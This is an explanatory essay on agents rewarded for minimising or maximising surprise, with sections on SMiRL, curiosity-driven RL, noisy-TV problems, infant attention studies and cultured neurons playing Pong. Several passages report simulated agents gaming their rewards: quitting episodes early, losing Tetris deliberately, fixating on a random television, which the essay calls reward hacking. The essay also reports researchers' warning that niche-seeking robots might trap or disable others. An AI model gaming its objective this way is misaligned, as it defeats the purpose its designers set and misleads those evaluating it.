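If the agent has no preference between 0 and 1, it goes to room B for the 8 bits of information there. If it prefers zeros, it goes to the silent room D, as the surprise minimiser did, but for a different reason. If it prefers ones, D is the worst room, even though the agent can predict every observation there with certainty.

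The last row would also describe an agent that had spent its life in room A, where 90% of the flips land heads, and learned its preferences from what it saw. It would choose to stay in A. Its model of room D is just as accurate, so the robot with the log would move there at once. When an active-inference agent takes its preferences from its own past, it seeks the observations it has had most often, even if it could predict others better.

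## Simulated agents rewarded for expected or unexpected states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built an agent that takes its preferences from its own past in much this way. Their method, *SMiRL* (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), rewards the agent more for reaching states like those it has already been in, and gives it no reward for winning the game it is playing. Other researchers had for decades rewarded agents for surprise instead, hoping that they would explore. Both kinds of agent have learned to play video games well, and both have failed in environments that didn't suit them.

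### How SMiRL works

During an episode, which is one run of a game or simulation, the agent records the states it has been in and fits a probability density to them. After each action, its reward is the logarithm of the probability this density assigns to the new state, so a surprise of 3 bits earns it −3. It then adds the state to the record and refits the density. The record starts empty in every episode, but the policy carries over and improves through ordinary reinforcement learning.

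The agent uses simple densities. For a small version of Tetris, with a board four squares wide and ten high, the density records the share of frames in which each square has been full. If a square has been full in 2 of 10 frames, it has 2.32 bits of surprise when full and 0.32 when empty. The agent adds up the surprise for all 40 squares as if they were independent. For simulated robots, it fits a separate bell curve to each joint's rotation and each limb's velocity.

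SMiRL's density ignores the order of events, so it captures less than a world model would. Suppose the repeating pattern in room B has four 1s and four 0s. The density records only that half of the observations were 1s, so each step still takes about 1 bit to encode long after an agent with a world model would have learned the pattern. The reward therefore favours states that recur and does not count changes that a better model could have predicted.

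The reward for a state depends on the states recorded so far in the episode, so the same board can earn a high reward in one episode and a low reward in another. Berseth and colleagues therefore give the policy the current state, the density's parameters and the number of steps so far. The policy can then learn that an unusual state now will shift the density and make later states less surprising. In their example, a robot in changeable weather builds a shelter. The inside of the shelter is unfamiliar at first, but it varies less than the weather, so over a long episode the robot experiences less total surprise than it would outside.

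### Results in unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become more disordered unless the agent intervenes. They compared SMiRL with two novelty-seeking agents and an oracle trained on the game's real reward. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) agent is rewarded for its error in predicting features of the next state. The Random Network Distillation (RND) agent is rewarded for its error in predicting the output of a fixed random network, an error that tends to be high for states unlike any it has seen.

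| Environment | Source of disorder | SMiRL agent | Novelty-seeking agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | New pieces fill the board | Clears rows and stops dying | Build ever more varied piles |
| Two Doom scenarios | Enemies throw fireballs | Dodges the fireballs | Score worse as training goes on |
| Robot near a cliff | Slides towards the edge | Braces against the ground | Jumps off |
| Robot on a treadmill | Platform moves backwards | Jumps forward to stay on longer | Rolls around |
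| Robot on a pedestal | Random shoves and thrown boxes | Stays on top | Jumps off |

After 3,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played Tetris about as well as the oracle and no longer died. The researchers suggest that SMiRL's reward may work better for learning the game than the game's own reward, which is −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. SMiRL's reward changes with every piece, so the agent learns that a board is getting worse long before it loses.

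The method works here because doing nothing leads to new states. A neglected Tetris board fills up differently each time, and a robot that falls can land in many positions. To measure this, the researchers estimated how much a SMiRL agent could lower the entropy of the states it visited, and how much an RND agent could raise it, compared with a random policy.

| Game | RND, change in entropy | SMiRL, change in entropy | Sum |
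|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover (Doom) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| River Raid (Atari) | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A large negative sum marks an unstable environment, where random play already produces almost as much variety as an agent could find by seeking it, and reducing that variety takes skill. In Berzerk, random play produces little variety, and finding more takes effort. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games for this reason. The measure also depends on how well the agents learn. In River Raid, the SMiRL agent failed at its own objective, ending with more entropy than the random policy.

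### Hiding, quitting and searching

An agent can reduce its total surprise by ending an episode early, and SMiRL agents learned to do this. In the Doom scenarios, they finished the episode as soon as possible to return to a familiar starting scene, so the researchers had to switch on "god mode", which stops the player from dying. In Tetris, the agent quickly stacked its pieces in a single tower, which lost the game while the board was still orderly. The researchers added soft resets, which clear the board after a loss but continue the episode and the agent's record of past states, so that losing no longer let it avoid further surprise. The Tetris agent learned to play skilfully only after the researchers had removed this easier way of earning the reward.

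The agent could also accept more surprise early on to have less later. In a simulated haunted house, enemies chase the agent, and a safe room lies beyond doors that move in each episode. The best policy searches for the doors, which raises surprise early in the episode and lowers it afterwards, just as a long stay made room B a better choice than room A. But SMiRL reached the safe room only when the researchers added a bonus for visiting new locations. Likewise, the treadmill robot developed a better gait once it also had a novelty bonus. An agent that learns by trial and error may therefore never try the plan that scores best on its objective.

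The two rewards can work together because the novelty bonus measures surprise against all the agent's experience in training, while SMiRL measures it against only the current episode. An agent can therefore try many behaviours over the course of training and still settle into one of them within each episode.

Berseth and colleagues also filled the record in advance with boards that a user wanted, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble them. The density then served the same purpose as Wentworth's goal code. Without those boards, the density held only the agent's own experience, and the same line of code made the agent prefer the familiar.

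Researchers later added SMiRL's reward to an ordinary one. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, simulated an agent that sets hourly electricity prices for office workers to reduce the building's bill. With a weight of 0.12 on low surprise, the agent converged after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 without the surprise term, and ended with the same reward. A weight of 0.01 made no difference, and weights of 0.25 or more gave worse results than no weight, perhaps because they discouraged exploration. Even the successful agent learned to push demand into the hours just before the peak price. This was consistent from day to day and cheap for the building, but such large spikes would strain a real grid.

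### An agent that chooses between more and less surprise

In a stable environment, SMiRL's reward favours doing nothing. If an agent stands still in an unchanging maze, every frame is the same, so the density soon gives that frame a probability near one and the reward rises towards its maximum of zero. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), a surprise-minimising agent stood in place in a maze, while an agent with the opposite reward explored it and reached the goal.

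They then built an agent that learns which of the two rewards to use. Before training, they measure the entropy H₀ of the states that a random policy visits. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses either to minimise or to maximise surprise, and at the end it scores its choice by

|H − H₀| / H₀

where H is the entropy of the states it visited. It usually repeats the choice with the higher average score, but adds a bonus to a choice it has seldom tried. The reasoning is that a random policy doesn't respond to anything, so an agent whose states are much more or much less varied must be controlling something. If maximising surprise raises the entropy by 30% and minimising it lowers the entropy by 10%, the agent will mostly maximise.

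The researchers compared the adaptive agent with agents that always minimised surprise, always maximised it, or trained on the real score. In the maze, only the maximising and adaptive agents reached the goal consistently. In Tetris, the adaptive agent learned to minimise surprise and survived full games. In another test, butterflies moved at random on a grid, and the agent scored a point for each one it caught. Catching a butterfly lowers entropy because it removes a moving object. On a 32-by-32 grid, the adaptive agent learned to minimise surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies without seeing the score. On a 10-by-10 grid, avoiding the butterflies changed the entropy about as much as catching them, and the agent settled on maximising surprise, which was the wrong choice for scoring points.

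The small grid shows the limit of the rule, which detects control over variety whether or not that control is useful. On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, the adaptive agent nearly matched the score-trained agent in Freeway and did well in Breakout, but learned little of use in Seaquest and Space Invaders. In the full Atari version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the minimising agent scored zero. The adaptive agent did slightly better than the maximising one, and the score-trained agent did best.

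### Reducing uncertainty about what is out of sight

SMiRL assumes that the agent can see the whole state. If part of the world is out of view, an agent can keep its surprise low by looking away from whatever changes. Rhinehart and colleagues tested this in a simulation with an empty room and a busy room, where particles moved around until the agent tagged them, which stopped them permanently. The agent saw only a small area around itself. When SMiRL's reward used these partial views, the agent often hid in the empty room.

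Their own agent maintains a belief, a probability distribution over hidden states, which it updates from each image. They also average its beliefs over the episode so far. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the beliefs at each step and q̄ is their average, the entropy of q̄ splits exactly into two parts:

H(q̄) = average of H(qₜ) + average of KL(qₜ ‖ q̄)

The first term of the sum measures how uncertain the agent is at a typical moment, and the second measures how much its beliefs change over time. To make the total small, an agent must know where things are and keep them there.

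Suppose a particle jumps at random between four places at every step. The agent can ignore it, keep it in view or stop it.

| Behaviour | Uncertainty (bits) | Movement of beliefs (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep watching | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rhinehart and colleagues tried a reward for each column. "Certainty" penalises uncertainty, so watching the particle scores as well as stopping it. "Niche creation" penalises the total, so only stopping the particle gets a perfect score. Their main reward, IC2 (intrinsic control via information capture), penalises the movement of beliefs. They also tried rewarding information gained about the hidden state, alone and combined with niche creation.

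They tested these agents in the two rooms, in a 3D room where the agent could trap or freeze a bouncing box, and in a Doom arena where it could turn and shoot approaching monsters. The expert in the last row had information hidden from the others.

| Reward | Particles stopped | Time box was captured | Monsters shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + information | 92% | 84% | 0.0 |
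| Niche creation | 50% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Information | 0% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on partial views | 25% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Random actions | 61% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Expert | 98% | 95% | 28.0 |

The SMiRL agent did worse than random actions in all three worlds, as we would expect if it was avoiding the moving objects. The information agent sought them out and watched them. In the arena, it turned until a monster was close and then kept the monster in view, because each move the monster made gave it new information. The IC2 agent found the monsters and shot them almost as reliably as the expert.

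The formula for IC2 doesn't fully explain this success. In the one-particle example, it gives a perfect score to an agent that never looks, because a belief that stays equally vague doesn't change. The niche creation reward is the one that ranks stopping the particle above other behaviours, yet agents trained on it did worse than random actions. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute IC2's advantage in the arena to its tolerance of uncertain beliefs, which encourages the agent to explore. As in the haunted house, what an agent learned depended on what it came across in training as well as on which behaviour its reward ranked highest.

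An agent whose model contains no moving particles can't be uncertain about where they are, so it has no reason to look for them. The researchers therefore trained a separate policy to go wherever the model was unreliable, and used its experience to improve the model. They warn that several robots with niche-seeking rewards might learn to trap or disable one another, and that a single robot might do the same to living things, since a trapped animal is easier to predict.

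### Rewarding prediction error

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) had already tested the opposite reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Their agents predicted features of the next frame from the current frame and the action, and received the prediction error as their reward. They never saw the score or a signal that the game had ended, but agents using one kind of learned features still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers suggest that game designers reward progress with new sights. In Breakout, for example, knocking out bricks leaves patterns that are harder to predict.

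Dying sent these agents back to the start, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so they learned to stay alive. The SMiRL agents in Doom learned to end their games to return to the familiar opening scene. Neither reward included a term for survival.

An agent's prediction error comes from randomness in its environment as well as from what it hasn't yet learned. To test whether this mattered, Burda and colleagues put a television in a 3D maze and gave the agent a remote control that changed the screen to a random picture. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so it can keep earning rewards by pressing the button. The television drastically slowed the agents' progress towards the goal, although some eventually reached it in long runs. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

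The remote control matters because some of these agents use features meant to filter out noise. A network learns these features by using the frames before and after an action to predict which action the agent took, so they tend to leave out anything the agent can't affect. This should filter out a television that flickers by itself. But as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out, the filter fails when the agent's own actions cause the noise. The surprise-adaptive agent might have the same weakness. If it kept pressing the button, it would see more varied pictures than a random policy that pressed it occasionally, and the selection rule would count the difference as control.

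### Rewarding information

An agent can avoid the television if its reward cancels out the noise. The agent in *World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot and colleagues, 2019) predicts the same future observation twice, with and without its latest observation. Its reward is how much the latest observation lowers its surprise at the future one. A frame of white noise doesn't help to predict any later frame, so both predictions are equally bad and the reward is about zero.

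They tested this reward, called NDIGO, in a building with five rooms. One room contained an object that stayed still during each episode but changed position between episodes, and another contained an object that jumped to a random place at every step. The table shows how many of the 400 steps in an episode each agent spent with each object in view.

| Reward | Still object | Random object |
|---|---|---|
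| Random actions | 14.1 | 24.6 |
| Prediction error | 0.1 | 158.3 |
| Recent improvement in prediction | 27.3 | 22.5 |
| ICM | 144.8 | 23.8 |
| NDIGO, one step ahead | 120.9 | 19.1 |
| NDIGO, four steps ahead | 300.4 | 1.4 |

The agent that earned its prediction error almost never saw the still object. NDIGO avoided the noise, especially when it looked four steps ahead.

The NDIGO agent was less successful with an object that wandered one square at a time. The object moves randomly, but its current position helps predict its next one, so each observation keeps providing a little information. When the agent looked one step ahead, it watched the wandering object for 356 of the 400 steps and never saw the still one. When it looked four steps ahead, where an observation is less informative, it watched the wandering object for 0.4 steps and the still one for 290.5. But a longer horizon isn't always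 better. In a maze with six rooms, only the agents that looked one or two steps ahead reached the last room. Rewarding information gain solves the problem of pure noise, but it doesn't settle which information is worth having.

### Rewarding learning progress

In theory, Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement in prediction also cancels out noise, but Azar and colleagues' agent rewarded this way did little better than one acting at random. They observe that it is harder to train than an agent rewarded for its prediction errors. A common shortcut for estimating improvement is to measure the surprise of an observation before and after updating the model on it.

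The running estimate for coins shows how this reward can fail. If the first flip lands heads, the estimate lowers the surprise of heads from 1 bit to 0.415, so the agent appears to have improved by 0.585 bits, whether the coin is fair or always lands heads. After 100 flips of a fair coin, half of them heads, the agent still appears to improve by 0.014 bits per flip, because each update fits the estimate to the flip just seen. After 100 heads in a row, the apparent improvement is only about 0.00007 bits, so an agent with this reward would, if anything, prefer the noise of the fair coin.

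*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes robust exploration in the presence of noisy televisions as an open question. It proposes a reward called Learning Progress Monitoring, inspired by evidence that people track their own progress when they explore. Transitions that can't be learned should produce no progress and therefore no reward.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, begin with the improvement that each update makes to the model's predictions of everything the agent has seen so far. Calculating this directly would require the agent to go back over its whole history at every step. But if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, most of the terms cancel. What remains for each observation is

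error when it arrived − error under the final model

Over the agent's lifetime, these terms add up to the same total as Schmidhuber's rewards when the model's own bits are left out. The agent can't know its final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain after each update. The critic can become accurate before the world model does because it only has to learn how hard a situation is to predict, not what will happen in it.

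Bhaskara and Wang show that older rewards are special cases of their own. Setting the final error to zero gives the reward for raw prediction error, which is correct only in a world without noise. Replacing the final error with the error after one update gives the shortcut that failed with the coins. If error is measured as surprise and the model can learn everything learnable, the average reward is the KL divergence, so the agent seeks unfamiliar data and is indifferent to randomness.

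In a simulated grid with both learnable and random transitions, this reward trained a world model faster and to higher accuracy than rewards for raw error, rarely visited places or novelty measured by RND. The grid was deliberately simple, so the result doesn't yet show that a critic can distinguish noise in camera images from patterns the model could still learn. Real models also have limits, and the critic treats anything the model can't learn as noise.

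### Planning towards uncertainty

Most curiosity-driven agents are rewarded after a surprising event, so they have to find something new by chance before they can learn to return to it. In *Enter the Void*, Sundar, Luo and Wang (2025) built an agent that plans ahead to find uncertainty. They started with Dreamer, which learns a world model from images and trains its policy on imagined experience. Their version imagines 256 possible routes and scores each by a weighted sum of expected reward and the entropy of the predicted states. It also learns how far ahead to plan, how much weight to give entropy, and when to abandon a plan.

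In 3D mazes with a new layout each time, the agent found three boxes 50% faster than ordinary Dreamer by the end of training, and its policy converged in 60% as many steps. In the hardest mazes, with a single path to the boxes, its episodes were 20% shorter. A version that replanned at every step did worse, which suggests that part of the gain came from sticking to plans.

Sundar and colleagues contrast their method with a 2018 planner that steered towards states that were rewarding and had low entropy. They argue that this works only after training has finished. During training, such an agent avoids states where its model's predictions are uncertain, so it stops collecting the data that would improve the model.

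Predicted entropy includes noise, so an agent that maximised it alone would choose room C, as the surprise maximiser did. Sundar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the expected reward to draw the agent away from noise. Their mazes do little to test this solution, because the walls don't move during an episode and most of the uncertainty is about what lies round the next corner. They also describe the opposite failure, where a rare action would open up something new, but it is absent from the model's training data and the model confidently predicts nothing unusual. Their method can't find such places, because it searches only where the model is uncertain. They tested it in one kind of environment and with one world model.

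### What the programmers supplied

In all of these experiments, programmers wrote the preference for or against surprise into the reward. They also decided what counted as a state, and Berseth and colleagues note that adding or removing one kind of observation can change what a low-surprise agent does. The experiments show what such rewards produce, but because the preference was built in, they can't establish that an agent trained to deliver parcels or predict images would learn to prefer low surprise.

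We also can't infer a preference for low surprise from behaviour. The SMiRL agent and the oracle both kept the Tetris board clear, but only the SMiRL agent was rewarded for low surprise. Hugessen and colleagues came closer to testing for this preference with their measurements on MinAtar, although they made them for another purpose. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, agents trained on the game's score visited states with about the same entropy as a random player did. This suggests that learning to score points made the agents neither seek nor avoid variety, though the density used to estimate entropy was simple and could have missed a difference.

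## Experiments on infants, adults and cultured neurons

Nobody writes a reward function for an infant or a neuron culture, so any preference they have for familiar data did not come from a programmer. For the same reason, researchers don't know their objective, if they have one, and must infer it from ratings, glances and electrical activity.

### Liking what has been seen before

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people made-up words, characters resembling Chinese writing and photographs of faces, some only once or twice and others up to 25 times. People later rated the items they had seen more often as better or more likeable, although nothing pleasant had come with them. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. In 1989, Robert Bornstein pooled 208 experiments on it and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure explained about 7%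 of the variation in liking.

An effect of this size is easy to miss in a small experiment. In *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect*, 24 people preferred advertising images they had already seen to new ones, by about half a standard deviation. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, another 24 people showed no such preference with portraits.

Repeated exposure raises liking only up to a point. According to *Headlines win elections*, earlier studies found reliable effects with about 10 presentations, but for some stimuli the effect reversed, especially at 30 or more. The turning point varies. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, 21 people preferred melodies they had heard 32 times to new ones, while two or eight hearings made no reliable difference. In *Changing the Tune*, people heard music that expressed one emotion, and they liked that emotion in music less as the number of presentations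 rose from one to eight. After eight, they preferred music with a contrasting emotion.

If people simply liked low surprise, their liking might level off but it shouldn't fall. The reward in SMiRL keeps rising as a state recurs. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a common two-factor explanation, in which people warm to a stimulus as they learn that it is harmless and then get bored with it. It also describes work by the psychologist Stang, who found that repeated exposure involves learning and argued that learning is rewarding. People learn simple stimuli faster, so they may tire of them sooner. This is close to Schmidhuber's proposal, but it concerns how much people enjoy a stimulus rather than whether they seek it out.

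Familiarity also doesn't make everything more pleasant. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had people smell a range of odours in several sessions. All the odours became more familiar, but only the neutral and mildly pleasant ones became more pleasant. The very pleasant ones may have had little room to improve, but that doesn't explain why the unpleasant ones didn't improve. So familiarity can shift a weak preference, but it doesn't replace people's initial preferences.

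It is unclear whether people have to notice the exposures. Some experiments found stronger effects when the images flashed by too quickly for people to be aware of them. *Exposure Is Not Enough* points out that these images also appeared for less time, and that Bornstein's analysis had found stronger effects for exposures of under a second. In its own experiments, which kept the duration equal, people liked the repeated images more only if they had been aware of them. This is evidence against the idea that the brain unconsciously tracks how often it has met each thing and prefers what it has met most.

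These experiments don't show what people would choose to look at next, because the researcher decides what they see and how often, then asks for a rating. The rating measures how pleasant the item is now, but the choice of what to sample also depends on what the person might learn and how tired they are of the alternatives. Someone can rate an old song above anything released this year and still put on a new album. *Headlines win elections* comes closer to measuring a choice, because exposure to fictitious news changed how people voted, but voting for a familiar candidate doesn't show that someone wants to read more headlines about that candidate.

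### When infants look at the familiar

Infants can't give ratings, so researchers measure how long an infant looks at a stimulus. An advantage of this method is that the infant partly controls the exposure, because turning away changes the data it gets, as it does for the robot that turns back at the stairs.

Hunter and Ames published the most influential account of infants' preferences in 1988. They proposed that an infant who has seen an image briefly will prefer it to a new one, because the infant still has something to learn from it. Once the infant has learned what it can from the image, it will prefer the new one. The switch should come sooner for older infants and for simpler images.

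Psychologists call the early stage a familiarity preference, but it differs from the preference that keeps the robot in its corridor. The robot has more reason to stay as it gets to know the corridor better, while these infants lose interest in an image as they get to know it. If Hunter and Ames are right, infants look at partly familiar images because they can still learn from them.

The evidence for the early stage is weaker than its place in textbooks suggests. *ManyBabies 5* describes infants' preferences as still poorly understood and sets out a plan for a large multi-laboratory study of how age, familiarity and complexity affect them. The plan predates data collection, so it contains predictions but no results. In *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults*, participants preferred new images after long exposure to an old one, as expected, but showed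 no preference for the old one after short exposure.

### Surprise in bits, and when infants look away

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) calculated how complex a display was. For decades, researchers had judged complexity by eye or inferred it from how long infants looked, which was the behaviour they wanted to explain. Kidd and her colleagues showed 42 infants, aged seven or eight months, animations of a box that opened and closed every two seconds. The first opening always revealed a toy. After that, the toy appeared with a probability that the researchers had set for that animation, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. An eye tracker ended the animation when the infant had looked away for one second.

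To calculate surprise, they assumed an ideal learner that counts events. If event k has occurred nₖ times out of N, and there are K kinds of event, the learner gives it a probability of

(nₖ + 1) / (N + K)

This is the running estimate used earlier for coins, except that it starts with one imagined occurrence of each event instead of half of one. If the toy has appeared ten times in a row, its next appearance has a probability of 11/12 and carries 0.13 bits of surprise, while an empty box carries 3.58 bits. If the toy has appeared five times out of ten, either outcome carries 1 bit.

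Infants were most likely to look away from events with very low or very high surprise, and least likely to look away from events with a surprise of about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 42%.

Kidd and colleagues then checked whether the U could arise because extreme values occur late in a sequence, when infants are tired anyway. They used a method that biostatisticians developed to study deaths, in which a subject who has "died" (here, looked away) provides no further data. The U was still present but barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), with each standardised unit of squared surprise raising the chance of looking away by 5%. The regression also did not account for each infant contributing many trials, so the p-value may be too low.

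Their other experiment gave a much clearer result. Thirty infants watched different toys pop up from three boxes, in sequences ranging from constant repetition to near disorder. The same unit of surprise raised the chance of looking away by 31%, or by 43% if the learner predicted each event from the one just before it. When the researchers put both versions of surprise into one regression, only the version based on the previous event still predicted when infants looked away.

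These results are hard to reconcile with an infant that either simply minimises surprise or maximises prediction error. The first should watch a box that never changes, and the second, like the agents that Burda and colleagues trained, should be most attentive when a toy vanishes after ten appearances. Kidd and colleagues also use the curve to explain why infants sometimes prefer novelty and sometimes familiarity. Infants attend more to the more surprising of two displays if both lie on the left side of the U, and to the less surprising one if both lie on the right.

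### Surprise compared with learning

Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants look away from very surprising events because these may be a sign that there is nothing to learn. But a U-shaped curve for surprise isn't good evidence for this explanation. In the experiment with one box, the toy appears half the time in the most random animation, so each event has about 1 bit of surprise, which is close to the value infants prefer. The highest surprise comes from rare exceptions in otherwise very regular sequences.

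We can see the difference by calculating what the ideal learner expects the next time each of two boxes is opened. One box has always held the toy, and the other has held it half the time.

| Openings seen | Always full, surprise (bits) | Always full, information (bits) | Half full, surprise (bits) | Half full, information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.06 |
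| 20 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

"Information" here means what the learner expects to find out about how often the toy appears. It falls at nearly the same rate for both boxes, so an infant who wanted information would tire of both at about the same time. An infant who wanted about 1.25 bits of surprise would instead keep watching the random box long after leaving the constant one.

The regression can't easily distinguish these infants, because expected information in this task depends almost entirely on how long the infant has been watching, and the regression removes the average effect of that time. To separate the two explanations, researchers need tasks in which surprise and learning diverge.

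*A stimulus-computable rational model* makes such a comparison. The model combines a neural network that processes images with an ideal learner that decides how long to look at them. The learner takes noisy samples of an image and keeps looking while further samples are worth taking. The researchers compared versions of the model in which the value of a sample depended on surprise, on the information just gained, or on the information expected from the next sample. They fitted these versions to data from infants and adults in two experiments. One varied how often participants saw an image before a new one appeared. The other varied how the new image differed, for example in the animal's pose, its identity or the number of animals. Both versions based on information fitted the looking times better than the version based on surprise.

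Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*. Eight-month-olds watched shapes appear in different places on a screen, more predictably in some sequences than in others. The researchers calculated the surprise of each event, the predictability of the sequence, and how much the event changed an ideal learner's beliefs, which they treated as learning progress. All three helped explain the infants' eye movements, but infants were more likely to keep watching while learning progress was high.

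In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues let adults move freely between four guessing games, one of which was random and so impossible to learn. They modelled people's choices using each person's recent success rate, rate of improvement, or both. The models that included improvement fitted best. Recent success mattered too, mainly because people used it to avoid games that were too easy. Someone who only wanted to predict well would have stayed with the easiest game.

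These results fit an agent rewarded for learning much better than one rewarded for low surprise, but they don't show that people calculate their learning progress exactly as Schmidhuber defined it. The infant study measured progress as a change in an ideal learner's beliefs, while the adult study measured it as a change in the participants' scores.

*Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reviews findings that people attend more to structured than to random information, and that infants, children and adults favour material of medium complexity. One explanation it considers is that learners look for sources containing slightly more than they already know. If so, the ideal level of complexity would rise as they learn, rather than stay at a fixed value such as 1.25 bits.

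People don't attend to every regularity, though. *No evidence for an attentional bias towards implicit temporal regularities* reports experiments in which one stimulus appeared at perfectly even intervals. If predictability alone attracted attention, this stimulus should have had an advantage, but it had none at either speed tested. The paper raises the possibility that the rhythm was too simple to be interesting. That would fit the other results, but almost any failure to find an effect could be explained this way unless someone measured complexity beforehand.

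### Neurons that control a game

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tested whether a much simpler system avoids surprise. They took their hypothesis from active inference, and Friston was a co-author. They grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on chips and connected the chips to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. Each chip had thousands of electrodes and held up to about a million cells. They called the system DishBrain.

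Eight electrodes stimulated the neurons with electrical pulses. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. The software counted the neurons' own electrical spikes in two other sets of regions. More activity in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.

After a hit, all eight electrodes fired together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, electrodes fired at random places and times for four seconds. The neurons then had a four-second rest, and the ball set off in a random direction. The researchers reasoned that if neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, the culture should learn to hit the ball.

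They compared the average length of a rally in the first five minutes with the average over the next fifteen.

| Group | Sessions | Longer rallies later on? |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 | Yes |
| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 | Yes |
| Chips with nutrient liquid but no cells | 80 | No |
| Neurons that received no stimulation | 42 | No |
| Simulated paddle moved by random noise | 38 | No |

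The t-statistics for the improvements were 10.44 for human neurons and 6.15 for mouse neurons. If each test paired the early and late parts of a session, the average improvements were about 0.9 and 0.6 times the standard deviation of that change across sessions. These effects are fairly large, but the sessions came from only 20 cultures, and repeated sessions with the same culture are not independent evidence. The human neurons also started worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. Still, both kinds of neuron outperformed all the controls by the end.

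These controls rule out some mundane explanations. The noise-driven paddle moved more than any other but did no better, so extra movement wasn't enough to improve play. Kidney cells, which are electrically inactive, didn't improve either. However, the cultures seemed to start learning from scratch in each session, and the researchers found no robust learning from one day to the next.

### Was it the unpredictability?

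In a follow-up with 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback.

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Improved during the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Brief synchronised pulses | Random pulses, a rest and a random restart | Yes |
| Silent | No special pulses | Silence and a random restart | No |
| No feedback | No special pulses | Ball bounces off the wall and play goes on | No |

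Late in the session, the cultures in the stimulus condition had the longest rallies relative to their performance at rest, followed by those in the silent condition and then those with no feedback. Information about the ball was therefore not enough to produce learning, and something also had to change when the culture missed.

The silent condition resembles the dark room. Nothing is easier to predict than silence, so a culture that minimised surprise from moment to moment would have a reason to miss the ball. Kagan and colleagues reply that a miss still leads to an unpredictable restart, so hitting the ball is less surprising overall. This could be right, but it depends on how well the culture predicts the ball during a rally and how far ahead it minimises surprise, and the experiment didn't measure either.

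The researchers measured the entropy of the neurons' own activity as a stand-in for average surprise. As they had predicted, it was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses. It also rose after silence and, once adjusted for the number of spikes, was even higher than after the random pulses. Yet the cultures learned less from silence. The researchers acknowledge that the entropy of the activity doesn't mirror the entropy of the input, and they call their results supportive but not conclusive.

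The larger problem is that the pulses after a hit and after a miss differed in more than predictability. The pulses after a miss had twice the voltage and lasted 40 times as long. The researchers chose the higher voltage partly because it should force neurons to fire whatever their state, and so disrupt the culture more. The cultures may therefore have learned to avoid strong disruption, whether or not it was predictable. The silent condition doesn't settle this, because it removed the pulses after both hits and misses.

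A better control would follow each miss with pulses of the same voltage, number and duration in a fixed pattern. Another would swap the feedback, with random pulses after hits and regular pulses of equal strength after misses, in which case a culture that avoids unpredictability should learn to miss.

Kagan and colleagues themselves mention a mechanism that needs no predictions. Rapid, regular stimulation may strengthen whatever connections were active during a hit, while irregular stimulation after a miss may break up the connections that led to it. A culture that kept only its successful arrangements would improve without representing the ball or expecting anything. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* describes the random pulses as a kind of punishment, in the reinforcement learning sense. The NESS (2022), a blog on science and scepticism, similarly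 describes the result as random firing that predictable stimulation reinforced when it happened to go in the right direction, and regards *Pong* as little more than a metaphor for this.

The published dispute was mostly about terminology. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 signatories, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) found the work useful for studying neural circuits but described the results as unsurprising, simple circuit responses.

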